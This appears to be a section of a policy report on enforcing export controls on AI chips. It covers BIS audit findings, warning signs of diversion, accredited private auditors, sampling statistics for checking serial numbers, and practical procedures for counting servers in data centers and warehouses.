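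The findings about selection, files and follow-up very likely apply to AI chips, because BIS uses the same general process and case system for its other checks. The auditors mention that specialists learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 controls on AI chips, by email. The failure to update the watch list could matter a great deal, because if a Malaysian reseller could not produce its servers and nobody added it to the list, its next license application would get no extra attention.

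The percentages are less likely to apply to AI chips. BIS blamed some of the delays on the workload at the height of the Russia sanctions. Suspicious shipments of AI chips should also be easier to find than shipments of the electronics and machinery that Russia seeks. A few companies make nearly all the servers, and each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so there are far fewer transactions to search.

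The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, covers China and Hong Kong and is in some ways closer to the chip problem. It reviewed 642 post-shipment verifications from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in the system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the software cannot send reminders.

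The public version of the June audit leaves out what the goods were. But any verification of H200 chips licensed for sale to China would depend on the same staff and software.

### Warning signs that point to a site

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not publish its targeting priorities, but its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs that sellers should watch for. A checker can use them to choose sites as well as customers.

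It is a warning sign if a customer never bought advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or if its purchases rose sharply afterward. An address is also suspicious if it is a home, a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or if a sanctioned company also uses it. Another warning sign is a recipient with no obvious need for the chips, such as a freight forwarder.

It is also a warning sign if a buyer refuses to say where it will install the chips or where its parent company is headquartered, or if a cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

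Many honest companies will show one or two of these signs. The AI boom took off after October 2022, for example, so nearly every new cloud company has bought its first advanced chips since then. Several signs together are more suspicious, so a firm that is two years old, has almost no website and gives a freight forwarder's address for 500 servers should be near the top of the list.

The most useful sign that a data center needs a physical check is that it lacks the power, cooling or space for the servers it has bought. Nvidia rates its eight-chip DGX B200 server at a maximum of about 14 kilowatts. A site with 1,250 of them would need about 18 megawatts to run them all at full power, not counting cooling. If the building has a 5-megawatt supply, it can run only about 350 at full power. The checker can ask for the electricity contract and floor plan before arranging a visit.

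There can be an innocent explanation. Companies sometimes receive servers before their building is ready and put them in storage. In that case the owner should be able to name the warehouse, and the checker should go there instead.

BIS's guidance also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts for advanced chips, enough for about 700 B200 servers, because a large site could rent computing power to Chinese companies for military work. For smuggling, too little power to run the chips is the more worrying sign, because chips that are running in a large data center have not left it. A checker who ranks sites only by size could spend most visits where the hardware is easiest to find.

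Smugglers can also read the guidance and avoid its warning signs by registering a better address, building a convincing website or buying an older company. So a checker should choose some sites at random, giving more weight to those with more chips. With 100 visits a year, it might use 70 for the most suspicious sites and choose the other 30 at random. If the random visits found problems as often as the targeted ones, the warning signs would not be working. BIS has no such comparison today, and the inspector general found that it has no real way to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

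### Private auditors with BIS accreditation

BIS's guidance suggests that sellers visit data centers themselves or use certified outside auditors to confirm what a customer has told them. Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring audits for some exports. An importer of AI chips would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditing firm, which would inspect sites and report any evidence of a violation. BIS would approve the firm's plan for each audit. BIS could make the audits a condition of a license, or waive the license requirement for buyers who accept an auditor.

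The candidates include the big accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas. The proposal also mentions manufacturers, but they seem a poor choice, at least for chips they made themselves, because a manufacturer that reports a good customer loses sales.

The paper estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. That is 840 inspections a year, almost half the number BIS now conducts for all goods worldwide. Covering two million chips would take up nearly all of BIS's current capacity, which helps explain why the paper looks to private firms.

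They put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about 0.005 percent of the purchase price, and call this an upper bound. That is roughly $3,000 per inspection, which looks low given that an auditor has to travel, sample serial numbers and examine the hardware. But even if inspections cost ten times as much, they would add only 0.05 percent to the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, consider on-site inspections costly and best suited to high-risk exports.

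Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with great uncertainty, that BIS would need three people for two to five months to set up the program and six to 14 people to run it.

The main objection is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor. An auditing firm that reports missing servers may lose the client, and other importers may avoid it. A company with something to hide would look for the most lenient firm on BIS's list. The authors expect competition to make audits cheaper and better, but it could also make them less strict.

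Some evidence from other industries indicates that it matters who employs the auditor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained auditors for its suppliers' factories, and found that the brand's own staff recorded more violations. The comparison covers only one company, and assessing factory working conditions takes more judgment than checking whether a server is in its rack. Still, it suggests that auditors will look harder when they work for the party that wants to know the truth.

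The proposal has some protection against lenient auditors. BIS could penalize a firm that failed to carry out its approved plan, and most firms would want to keep their accreditation because it would be valuable. But a firm could make every visit in the plan without checking thoroughly. For instance, it could let the client's staff choose which racks to open, or accept a vague explanation for a missing server.

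BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself. Importers would pay into a common fund and BIS would draw a firm at random for each site, so no firm would depend on pleasing a particular client. BIS should also repeat some of the inspections without telling the auditor which ones. Repeating 5 percent of 840 inspections would take 42 visits a year, which is well within BIS's capacity. If BIS found replicas at a site that an auditor had passed, the auditor would have to explain why it passed the site.

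With those two changes, the proposal seems worth trying, perhaps first in Malaysia and Singapore. Private auditors could handle the routine visits, which would free BIS's officers for the most suspicious sites. BIS would still have to do some of the work itself, because it cannot easily share intelligence reports with a private firm, and only the government can investigate a company that refuses entry.

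## How many serial numbers to check

A site usually has too many chips for a checker to examine them all. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) estimates that staff would need up to ten minutes to examine one chip. At that pace, one person would need about 1,700 hours to examine the 10,000 chips at the example site in Malaysia. Checking a random sample takes days, and the checker can calculate the detection probability beforehand. This is the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip, given how many are missing.

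### The chance of drawing a missing chip

Suppose the expected list has N serial numbers and D of the chips are missing. The checker draws n different serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The sample fails to detect any missing chips if all n are present, and the chance of this is easiest to calculate first.

The chance that the first chip is present is (N − D)/N. If it is, N − 1 numbers remain, of which N − D − 1 belong to chips that are present, so the chance for the second chip is (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). The checker multiplies n such fractions and subtracts the result from 1:

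Detection probability = 1 − [(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric formula. If the sample is small compared with the list, each draw hardly changes the odds for the next, and every fraction is close to 1 − D/N. That gives a much simpler approximation:

Detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − D/N)^n

For a detection probability p, the checker therefore needs about ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − D/N) checks. If 1 percent of the chips are missing and p is 95 percent, this approximation gives 299 checks and the exact formula gives 294. For 95 percent detection, the number of checks is about three divided by the missing share, which here is 3/0.01 = 300.

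The approximation is poor when the sample is a large part of the list. If only ten of 10,000 chips are missing, it gives 2,995 checks, but the exact number is 2,588. In such cases 1 − (1 − n/N)^D works better. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of being left out of the sample, and the check fails only if all D missing chips are left out.

The exact formula gives these sample sizes for the 10,000-chip site:

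| Chips missing | Share of site | Checks for 90% detection | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 100 | 1% | 227 | 294 | 448 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 449 | 581 | 878 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,056 | 2,588 | 3,689 |

The number of checks needed depends far more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site. To detect a 1 percent loss with 95 percent probability, a checker needs 258 checks at a site with 1,000 chips, 294 at one with 10,000 and 298 at one with 100,000. Checking 3 percent of the chips at every site would therefore be a poor way to detect a 1 percent loss. It would mean 30 checks at the smallest site, which would detect the loss only about a quarter of the time, and 3,000 at the largest, about ten times as many as needed.

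If all 294 chips are present, the checker knows that the sample would probably have revealed a loss of 100 or more. But this does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that nothing is missing. If ten chips were gone, the sample would have only a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of this size also gives a poor estimate of how many chips are missing. If one of the 294 is missing, the total loss could plausibly be anywhere from one chip to nearly 200, so the checker should draw many more serial numbers before estimating it.

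### What can make the calculation wrong

These figures are correct only if the list is complete, the draw is random and the checker assesses every sampled chip correctly. A sample drawn from the list cannot include chips that the owner left off it.

The checker should get the final list first, then have a computer pick serial numbers from it at random. Staff at the site should have no say in the choice. Suppose they say a room is closed for maintenance, and the 100 missing chips are all listed among the 2,000 in that room. The checker could examine all 8,000 other chips and find nothing wrong.

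Owners can also explain a missing chip by saying that it has just left for another site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests requiring data centers and warehouses to keep chips for a minimum period before shipping them on, so that owners cannot always use this excuse. If staff cannot produce a chip, the checker should not draw another serial number to replace it.

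The checker may accept a convincing replica as a real chip, which lowers the detection probability. The opposite mistake, taking an outdated record as a sign of diversion, is more common at honest sites. At the example site, about 22 serial numbers would be out of date after six months of repairs, and a sample of 294 would include at least one of them nearly half the time. If the checker treated every mismatch as diversion, the site would fail that often even with no chips missing.

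Nuclear inspections can also produce false alarms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An advisory group to the agency identified the probability of a false alarm as one of four quantities the agency needed to define, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. For chips, the repair log should explain most false alarms.

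### When whole servers are missing

The formula treats each serial number as an independent draw, but chips usually come eight to a server. If one chip in a server has gone to China, the other seven have probably gone with it. A checker who reads all eight numbers in one server therefore learns much less than one who reads a single number in each of eight servers.

Suppose 12 of the site's 1,250 servers are missing, along with the 96 chips in them. If the checker draws 304 chips individually from the whole list, the chips will be spread over about 274 servers, and the detection probability is about 95 percent. Drawing 38 servers and reading all the chips in them also covers 304 chips and is much less work, but the detection probability drops to 31 percent because the checker has looked for only 38 servers.

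The result is different if a thief has opened 96 servers and taken one module from each:

| Sample | Serial numbers checked | Detection if 12 whole servers are missing | Detection if 96 servers have each lost one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 chips drawn singly | 304 | 95% | 95% |
| All chips in 38 servers | 304 | 31% | 95% |
| One random chip in each of 275 servers | 275 | 95% | 93% |

The last plan seems best for most visits. It works well against both kinds of theft, and the checker never has to return to the same server for another chip. If the servers are running and software can list all eight modules at once, the checker may as well read them all, but should still visit 275 servers.

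Agricultural inspectors have a similar problem, because pests often cluster in a few boxes of a shipment. The International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures' *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* has a separate method for this case. Clustering is more extreme in rack-scale systems but easier to deal with, because a site with 10,000 accelerators in 72-chip racks has about 139 racks, so the checker can look at every rack and sample the chips inside.

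### Starting from the list or from the hardware

The examples so far are list-to-floor checks. The mathematics is the same for floor-to-list checks, but N is the number of chips in the building and D is the number missing from the list. Suppose the example site holds 10,400 chips, 400 more than are on the list. A checker who picks 77 chips on the floor and looks them up has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unlisted chip.

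Baker makes the same division in a plan for checking chips under an international treaty. In "diversion detection" inspections, inspectors pick identifiers from the declared list and ask to see the matching chips. In "undeclared item" inspections, they count the chips in the server rooms, check the identifiers on some of them and search the rest of the building. They also watch the exits in case someone moves chips out of a room they have not reached yet.

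Drawing a random sample from the floor is harder because there is no list to draw from. One solution is to number every rack position on the floor plan and draw from those numbers, but this leaves out any room not on the plan.

For export controls, list-to-floor checks should take up most of the visit, because the main concern is chips that have left the site. Some floor-to-list checks are also useful, because unlisted servers may have disappeared from another site, though they may only reflect poor bookkeeping. A checker could add 59 floor-to-list checks to the 294 list-to-floor checks, enough to detect unlisted chips if they make up 5 percent of the hardware.

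### Dividing a sample among sites and chip models

A company may keep its chips at several sites, and a checker then has to decide how many to examine at each. The IAEA solved this problem for nuclear plants, which keep uranium and plutonium in thousands of similar containers. A technical manual by the IAEA (1982) gives this formula for each group of containers, or stratum:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

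Here N is the number of items in the stratum and x is the amount of material in each. M is the total amount that the inspectors want to detect, and β is the chance of missing it that they will accept. M/x is the number of items a thief would have to take, which is D, so the formula is the second approximation above solved for n. In the manual's example, a plant has 12,000 items with 20 kilograms of uranium in each. The inspectors need to check 470 items to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kilograms, or 75 items.

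Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that an exact calculation never saves more than three checks over the approximate one in the cases that matter to the agency. The approximation is also close enough for chips. For the 10,000-chip site, it gives 60, 296 and 2,589 checks, while the exact numbers are 59, 294 and 2,588.

The inspectors calculate the sample for each stratum as if the whole loss had occurred there. These samples are large enough even if a thief takes a little from each stratum, because the thief then has to escape detection in every one. If the loss is split equally among three strata, the chance of escaping is about 37 percent in each and 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or 5 percent, in all three. In the manual's tests of three ways to divide a theft among seven strata, the inspectors miss it between 4.3 and 4.9 percent of the time.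 The manual also gives the best plan against a thief who chooses where to steal to maximize the chance of escaping, and its sample sizes are almost the same.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips at three sites, with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 chips. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a total loss of 100 chips, the checker needs to check 178, 89 and 30 chips at the three sites, or 297 in all. To have the same chance of detecting a 1 percent loss at each site separately, the checker needs to check 291, 284 and 258, or 833 in all. The larger sample makes sense if each site has its own license and the checker has to reach a separate verdict on each. If the concern is how many chips the company has diverted in total, most of the larger sample is unnecessary.

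The same formula can allow for different chip models if computing power replaces kilograms. Suppose a site has 5,000 H100s and 5,000 B200s, a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, and the checker wants to detect the loss of 100 H100-equivalents. A thief could cause that loss by taking either 100 H100s or 40 B200s. The checker therefore needs to check 148 H100s and 361 B200s.

If the checker put both models in one stratum and used the average, a thief could take only B200s and be more likely to escape detection. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the agency's formula assumes all items in a stratum weigh the same, which is rarely exactly true.

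### Several small samples instead of one large one

A checker with time for 300 checks a year can do them all at once or do 25 a month. If 100 of the 10,000 chips are already missing in January, a single sample of 300 that month has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. With monthly samples, the cumulative chance is 22 percent after one month, 53 percent after three, 78 percent after six and 95 percent after twelve.

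A checker who uses all 300 of the year's checks in January will not find out for nearly a year if chips disappear in February. With monthly samples, the first check that could detect the loss comes within weeks. Monthly samples also make it harder for an owner to borrow chips from another site for the day of the visit, because the owner would have to do so every month. They require more travel, so they are most practical where an inspector lives nearby or the checks can be done remotely.

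Each sample should come from the whole list, including serial numbers the checker has already seen. Leaving those out would cover more of the site, but the owner would then know that a chip that had passed would not be checked again and was safe to sell.

An international standard (ISO, 2022) describes another approach, with two stages. It keeps the average sample small by allowing a quick decision when the items are clearly very good or very bad. A chip checker might similarly begin with 294 serial numbers and draw more only after finding a few mismatches that the repair log does not explain.

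### The smallest loss worth detecting

No formula determines what D should be. The IAEA bases its choice on a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, but chips have no such natural threshold.

In a 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald sized the checks to detect 10,000 missing chips, because a leading AI cluster needs many thousands. If 10,000 of a million exported chips are missing, 229 random checks have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. Fist and Grunewald wanted that assurance for every six-month period, which takes about 460 checks a year, rounded to one chip in 2,000.

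That is a very small program for such a large problem, but it would usually miss smuggling on a smaller scale. The same paper says that ideally only tens or hundreds of chips a year would reach China. If smugglers had taken 500 chips, a sample of 229 would have only an 11 percent chance of detecting the smuggling. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024) says that specialized models, for tasks such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, need only tens to hundreds of controlled chips.

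One argument for the higher threshold is that 10,000 H100s would add less than 1 percent to the computing power that China is estimated to have made or imported legally. The alleged diversions on Epoch AI's list total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of that legal supply.

The number of chips that matters is likely to fall. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centers, so 20 sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of a single site with 100,000.

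For one site with 10,000 chips, a threshold of 100 seems reasonable. A hundred chips would be worth several million dollars, and 294 checks at ten minutes each would take about 49 hours. Lowering the threshold to ten chips would raise this to more than 430 hours. Even 49 hours is far more than an export control officer can spend on one visit at the current pace of about three a week, so BIS would need to send a team or make fewer visits.

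The threshold works better as a number of chips than as a percentage. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent loss is 1,000 chips, which few export officials would consider minor. Detecting a loss of 100 chips there takes about 2,950 checks. A threshold of 100 chips means checking about 3 percent of the list, however long it is.

Checking 3 percent of a million exported chips would take about 29,500 checks, just under the 30,000 a year that the larger program in the 2023 CNAS paper could handle if owners mailed the chips to US offices abroad. At the paper's prices, running that program at full capacity would cost about $17 million a year, only about $6 million more than making 500 checks, because most of the cost is for staff. If BIS ever pays for those offices, it should check much more than one chip in 2,000.

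### Shavit's proposal and what came after it

The idea of checking a random sample of AI chips comes largely from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which is about detecting forbidden training runs rather than smuggling. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of an owner's chips. They would first confirm each chip's serial number, which shows that the owner has not secretly sold it, then read the saved fingerprints and look for signs of tampering.

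The number of chips to examine in each monitoring period is:

s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

H is the number of calculations in the smallest training run the inspectors want to catch, and a is the number one chip can do per day. If the run lasts T days, it needs at least H/(aT) chips. Dividing that number by C, the number of chips the owner has, gives the share that took part, which has the same role as D/N above. The expression with e is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one fingerprint during a monitoring period of Tm days, if it saves an average of f fingerprints per day. Tm/T reduces the size of each sample when the run lasts longer than one monitoring period, because the inspectors then have several chances to catch it.

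Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM, for example, would have taken about 82 H100s one year. To detect a training run of that size with 90 percent probability, inspectors would have to examine 29 chips a year if the owner had 1,000, and 2,980 if the owner had 100,000.

Several owners could evade this by each contributing a few chips to the same run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock and sampling from that, much as the IAEA does with strata. For a run about four times the size of PaLM and a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, this would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, the checks would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

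Later papers simplified the method and put it to other uses. Baker dropped the fingerprint term, which left the ordinary sampling formula, and added the search for undeclared chips. The 2023 CNAS paper applied the formula to smuggling, where an inspector only needs to check the serial number and look for signs of tampering. Scher and Thiergart kept the random samples but warned that an owner might move chips and use them between visits. If that is a risk, they would add security cameras and controls at the exits.

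Sampling has since become a smaller part of most plans. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. These layers rely on security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) extends sampling to sales records. National authorities would compare declared chips with the complete records, and international inspectors would spot-check a sample of those records.

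Export-control proposals have also come to rely less on random inspections. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) makes six recommendations, including location software and rewards for whistleblowers, but does not recommend random inspections. Avellar and Grunewald still want inspectors to check a random sample of serial numbers, but partly to follow up when remote checks find something odd.

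Unlike visits, these newer methods can run continuously, but many of the technical ones still need development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though labor-intensive. Remote location checks work only on chips that are switched on and connected, so for servers in a warehouse, checking a random sample of serial numbers remains one of the few practical options.

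## Carrying out the count in a data center or warehouse

Once the checker has a list and a sample size, someone has to visit the site. The methods for the visit come largely from financial auditing, where auditors began routinely attending stock counts after a fraud in the 1930s.

### What auditing standards require

The president of McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, was a convicted swindler living under a false name. He invented a trade in crude drugs and forged papers for goods supposedly stored in Canada. When the fraud came to light in December 1938, about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets turned out not to exist, including some $10 million of inventory. The auditors had examined only the paperwork, because the standards of the time did not require them to inspect the goods. In 1939 the American accounting profession made attendance at inventory counts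 a normal part of an audit.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US, keeps this duty in its inventory standard, *AS 2510*. If a company relies on a physical count at or near the end of its financial year, the auditor should ordinarily be there to watch and test how staff do it. An auditor who has not confirmed the quantities this way cannot rely on the accounting records alone and must make or observe some physical counts. If an outside warehouse holds the stock, the auditor ordinarily asks the warehouse for written confirmation, and makes further checks if the goods are a significant part of the company's assets.

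The international equivalent is ISA 501, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Chartered Accountants Ireland explains that, under the UK and Irish version, the auditor must evaluate management's instructions for the count, observe whether staff follow them, inspect the stock and perform test counts. The auditor then checks whether the final records match the count results.

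Both boards have considered updating these rules. PCAOB staff were drafting a proposal to change its inventory requirements, which the board has described as some of its oldest. By November 2026, PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* no longer listed inventory among the current projects, so the old text stays in force. The international board discussed a first full draft of a revised ISA 501 in September 2026. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), it planned to review a version for public comment in December and, if it approves that version, to open the consultation in February 2027.

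These duties apply to inventory, which for chips mainly means goods that a company holds for sale. Servers in a reseller's warehouse are inventory, but servers in a cloud company's data center are fixed assets, because the company keeps them for years and sells their computing power. AS 2510 does not cover fixed assets, and the IAASB revision of ISA 501 is also limited to inventory. An auditor still needs evidence that a cloud company's servers exist, but may rely mostly on invoices, contracts and tests of the company's controls. A clean audit report on a cloud company therefore does not prove that an auditor counted its chips.

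### Choosing the date, the scope and the sites

A visit is easier to carry out if the company knows about it in advance, because the host government has time to consent, the records are ready, and a technician is there to open servers. But an unannounced visit leaves less time to hide a loss. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* lists unannounced procedures as a response to fraud risk, and an archived version of the PCAOB fraud standard gives the example of observing stock on unexpected dates or at unexpected locations. Avellar and Grunewald would base the choice on the risk level and the company's compliance history.

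*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies in which the highest level includes short-notice inspections. The paper describes the scheme's highest levels as not yet feasible, but those levels also include continuous monitoring and destructive hardware tests, which are much more demanding than a short-notice visit.

The checker can get most of the benefit of surprise by announcing the week and the country but not the building. American and Russian inspectors worked this way under the New START nuclear treaty. They named the base they wanted to see only after arriving in the country, and the host then had to stop moving weapons off it. A company with five data centers could prepare the paperwork for all five, but staging a false display in each would be expensive.

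The checker also has to choose between a full count and a sample, and the choice can differ for servers and the modules inside them. At the example site in Malaysia, a pair of inspectors who needed one minute per server could read the labels on all 1,250 in about 21 hours. They would find every listed server that was missing, unless someone had put its label on another machine. They could then randomly sample just the modules. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same count would take more than 200 hours, so a sample of servers makes more sense. Under the financial auditing standard AS 2510, a company may also estimate its stock from a statistical sample if its methods are reliable enough to give substantially the same result as a full count.

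A company with several sites might move hardware between them to satisfy each inspector in turn. In the salad oil scandal of 1963, a New Jersey company borrowed against storage tanks that held mostly water, and reportedly pumped the same oil from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors. The archived PCAOB fraud standard suggests that auditors consider counting at all locations on the same date.

Moving stock between sites to hide a shortage is harder with servers than with oil because servers have serial numbers. Suppose a company has sold 20 servers from one site and fills the gap with 20 from another. The replacements have the wrong serial numbers, so the company must either relabel them or write the first site's list after the move. To prevent the late list, the checker can demand the lists for all sites at once, with the same cut-off. Any serial number that appears on two lists then needs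 an explanation. The accounting firm Pease Bell warns in *Got multiple locations?* that weak cut-off procedures can also lead staff to count goods in transit twice or miss them.

If the lists for all sites are made at the same time, most companies probably don't need simultaneous counts, which require a team at every site. Simultaneous counts are worth the expense when the checker suspects false labels or has only quantities to check. The teams don't have to start at the same minute, because removing a heavy server, driving it across town and installing it again takes hours. For sites a flight apart, counts on consecutive days would usually be close enough.

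### Documents, names and a freeze on movements

Avellar and Grunewald would have the company submit its documents before the visit, including the export license, the end-use statement, the inventory list with serial numbers, the shipping and receiving logs, and a floor plan or rack map. A rack map gives the rack and position of every server. The checker can use it to plan a route and compare it with the building's own plans to see whether any room is missing.

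The company should also provide the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. The company could put an impostor on the list, so the checker should also call the law firm or the data center operator before the visit to confirm the names, using a phone number from an independent source.

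It helps to arrange access before the visit, because a refusal on the day could waste the trip. The inspectors need permission to take photographs, read-only access to the servers' management controllers, and a technician who can open the machines. If the company rents space in someone else's building, the landlord must also agree to let the inspectors in.

Once the inspectors arrive, no servers or modules should enter or leave the counted area without their knowledge. Pease Bell gives companies similar advice for ordinary stock counts. This restriction should not be a great burden. At 45 module replacements a year, the example site would replace less than one during a six-day visit. Staff can still make urgent repairs if they show the inspectors the removed part and its replacement. New deliveries can wait near the loading dock, where the inspectors count them separately.

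### Arriving and walking the site

The inspectors first confirm that they are in the right building by comparing the street address with the one on the license. They then check the identity of the people who meet them. Before counting anything, they should walk through the whole building with the floor plan, including storage rooms and loading docks. If they find a locked room that is not on the plan, or a row of empty racks where the plan shows servers, it is much easier to ask about it early in the visit.

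The company should learn which serial numbers are in the sample only after the inspectors arrive, and preferably in batches. If a count takes five days and staff see all 300 numbers on the first morning, they have up to five days to find substitutes for missing chips. The checker can instead release 60 numbers each morning. Working through each batch room by room saves walking, and the inspectors can make their floor-to-list checks on the way.

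Inspectors can easily misread a long serial number when they already know what it should be. It therefore helps if one inspector reads or scans the number from the machine without seeing the list, while the other compares it with the expected entry. The company's staff can guide the inspectors to the machines, but they should not read or scan the numbers.

### Reading serial numbers on running servers

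The inspectors can read rack labels and most server labels without interrupting any work. A server's label is on its case, often on a small tab that slides out at the front. If the label is on the top or side, the inspectors may need a mirror or a small camera to read it.

The data center's staff need software to identify the modules inside a running server. They can use the server's management controller if it can list the modules' serial numbers. Otherwise they can run a short command in the server's operating system, which takes seconds and does not disturb the customer's work. The controller is the better choice if a customer has rented the entire server, because staff may not be able to log in to the operating system.

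The controller runs whenever the server is plugged in, even if the server is switched off. When the server is off, the accelerators have no power, so the controller may display a list it saved earlier. The inspectors should confirm that the server is on and ask staff to refresh the list.

Inspectors also need to know that the numbers on the screen come from the machine in front of them, because staff could connect to a server in another city. Most servers have a locator light that staff can turn on through the controller to help technicians find the right machine. If an inspector asks staff to turn on the light and it blinks on the expected server, the connection is probably to that server. Someone who has altered the controller's software could still fake the list of modules, so high-risk sites also need tests of authenticity.

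Software can also count every module. A script could collect the serial numbers from all 1,250 controllers in a few hours, and the checker could compare all 10,000 serial numbers with the expected list before walking through the site. That would catch ordinary mistakes with little effort, such as a register that staff forgot to update after a repair. The data would still come from the owner's systems, so inspectors would use the physical sample to test it. If the script reports a module in a server that the inspectors find missing or empty, they have reason to doubt the rest of the output.

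### Opening servers and liquid-cooled racks

A technician has to shut a server down and open it before the inspectors can see whether all eight modules are there. Even then, a heat sink may cover the labels on the modules. The shutdown can also be expensive, because when thousands of accelerators are training one model, stopping a single server can halt the whole job until the operator restarts it from the last saved point.

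The inspectors should open only a few machines. They might pick ten at random on the first day and put numbered, tamper-evident seals on them. The operator would move the work to other servers overnight, and a technician would open the ten machines the next day while the inspectors watch. The delay lets the operator avoid an interruption, and the seals would show if anyone opened a machine overnight to put chips in an empty one.

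Opening ten servers is enough to detect widespread removal of modules but not occasional theft. If someone had removed modules from a quarter of the servers, the ten would include at least one of them about 94 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of the servers had lost modules, the chance would be 40 percent. Inspectors who find an empty socket should have more servers opened.

Liquid-cooled racks are harder to examine. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72 accelerators sit in 18 trays of four, with cooling plates clamped over the chips. A technician can shut down a tray and slide it out, and the coolant connections seal themselves as they separate. But removing the plates to read a label underneath is a repair job that risks leaks and damage, which a routine inspection does not justify.

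For these racks, inspectors can read the labels on the rack and trays, then use software to read the accelerators' serial numbers along with the chassis number, slot and tray. They might have a technician pull out one or two trays at the site to confirm there is hardware under the plates. Pulling even one tray can interrupt work across the whole rack, because the rack's 72 chips often work as a single unit.

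### Boxes in storage

In a warehouse, the servers have no power, and the inspectors may see only cartons with serial numbers printed on the outside. They can scan many of these labels quickly, but a label doesn't prove what is in the box. The archived PCAOB fraud standard suggests examining the contents of boxed items more rigorously and looking at how the goods are stacked, for example in hollow squares, where boxes surround an empty space and make a pile look larger than it is. An inspector should therefore have a forklift driver move some of the outer pallets.

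Inspectors would need to open a random sample of cartons, because opening every one would take far too long. If a warehouse had 1,250 cartons that were each supposed to hold a server, and 5 percent were empty or false, opening 59 at random would give at least a 95 percent chance of finding one of them. An eight-chip server can weigh well over 100 kilograms, so two inspectors and the warehouse staff might need half an hour to open, examine and reseal each carton, or 59 inspector-hours for the whole sample. Weighing the unopened cartons first would help, because an empty or half-empty one should be noticeably lighter than the others.

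A reseller may object that customers pay less for an opened box. The inspectors can close each box with a numbered seal and give the reseller a signed note explaining why they opened it. If the reseller still refuses to let them open a box, the inspectors should treat its contents as unverified.

Turning on a boxed server provides better evidence, but a warehouse may not have the high-voltage connections the server needs. The owner could take a few randomly chosen servers to a data center or repair shop and turn them on there, as long as an inspector travels with them.

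### When staff cannot produce an item

Even at an honest site, some of the sampled hardware will probably be in the wrong place or out for repair. The inspectors should give staff a fixed deadline to find a missing item, such as the end of the same day, and accompany them on the search. The inspectors should also write down the first explanation for the missing item and who gave it, because it is informative if the explanation later changes.

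| What the inspectors find | How they record it | What they do next |
|---|---|---|
| The item is elsewhere on the site | Present, in the wrong position | Ask for the work order that explains the move |
| The company has papers showing it returned the item to the maker | Absent, explanation pending | Confirm the return with the maker |
| Staff say the item is at another site | Absent | Have someone at that site find it the same day |
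| Staff have no explanation, or only an entry in their own register | Missing | Read the rest of the server if it is there, then enlarge the sample |

If the maker confirms that it received a missing module, the inspectors can treat the absence as explained. They should also find the replacement and add its serial number to the list.

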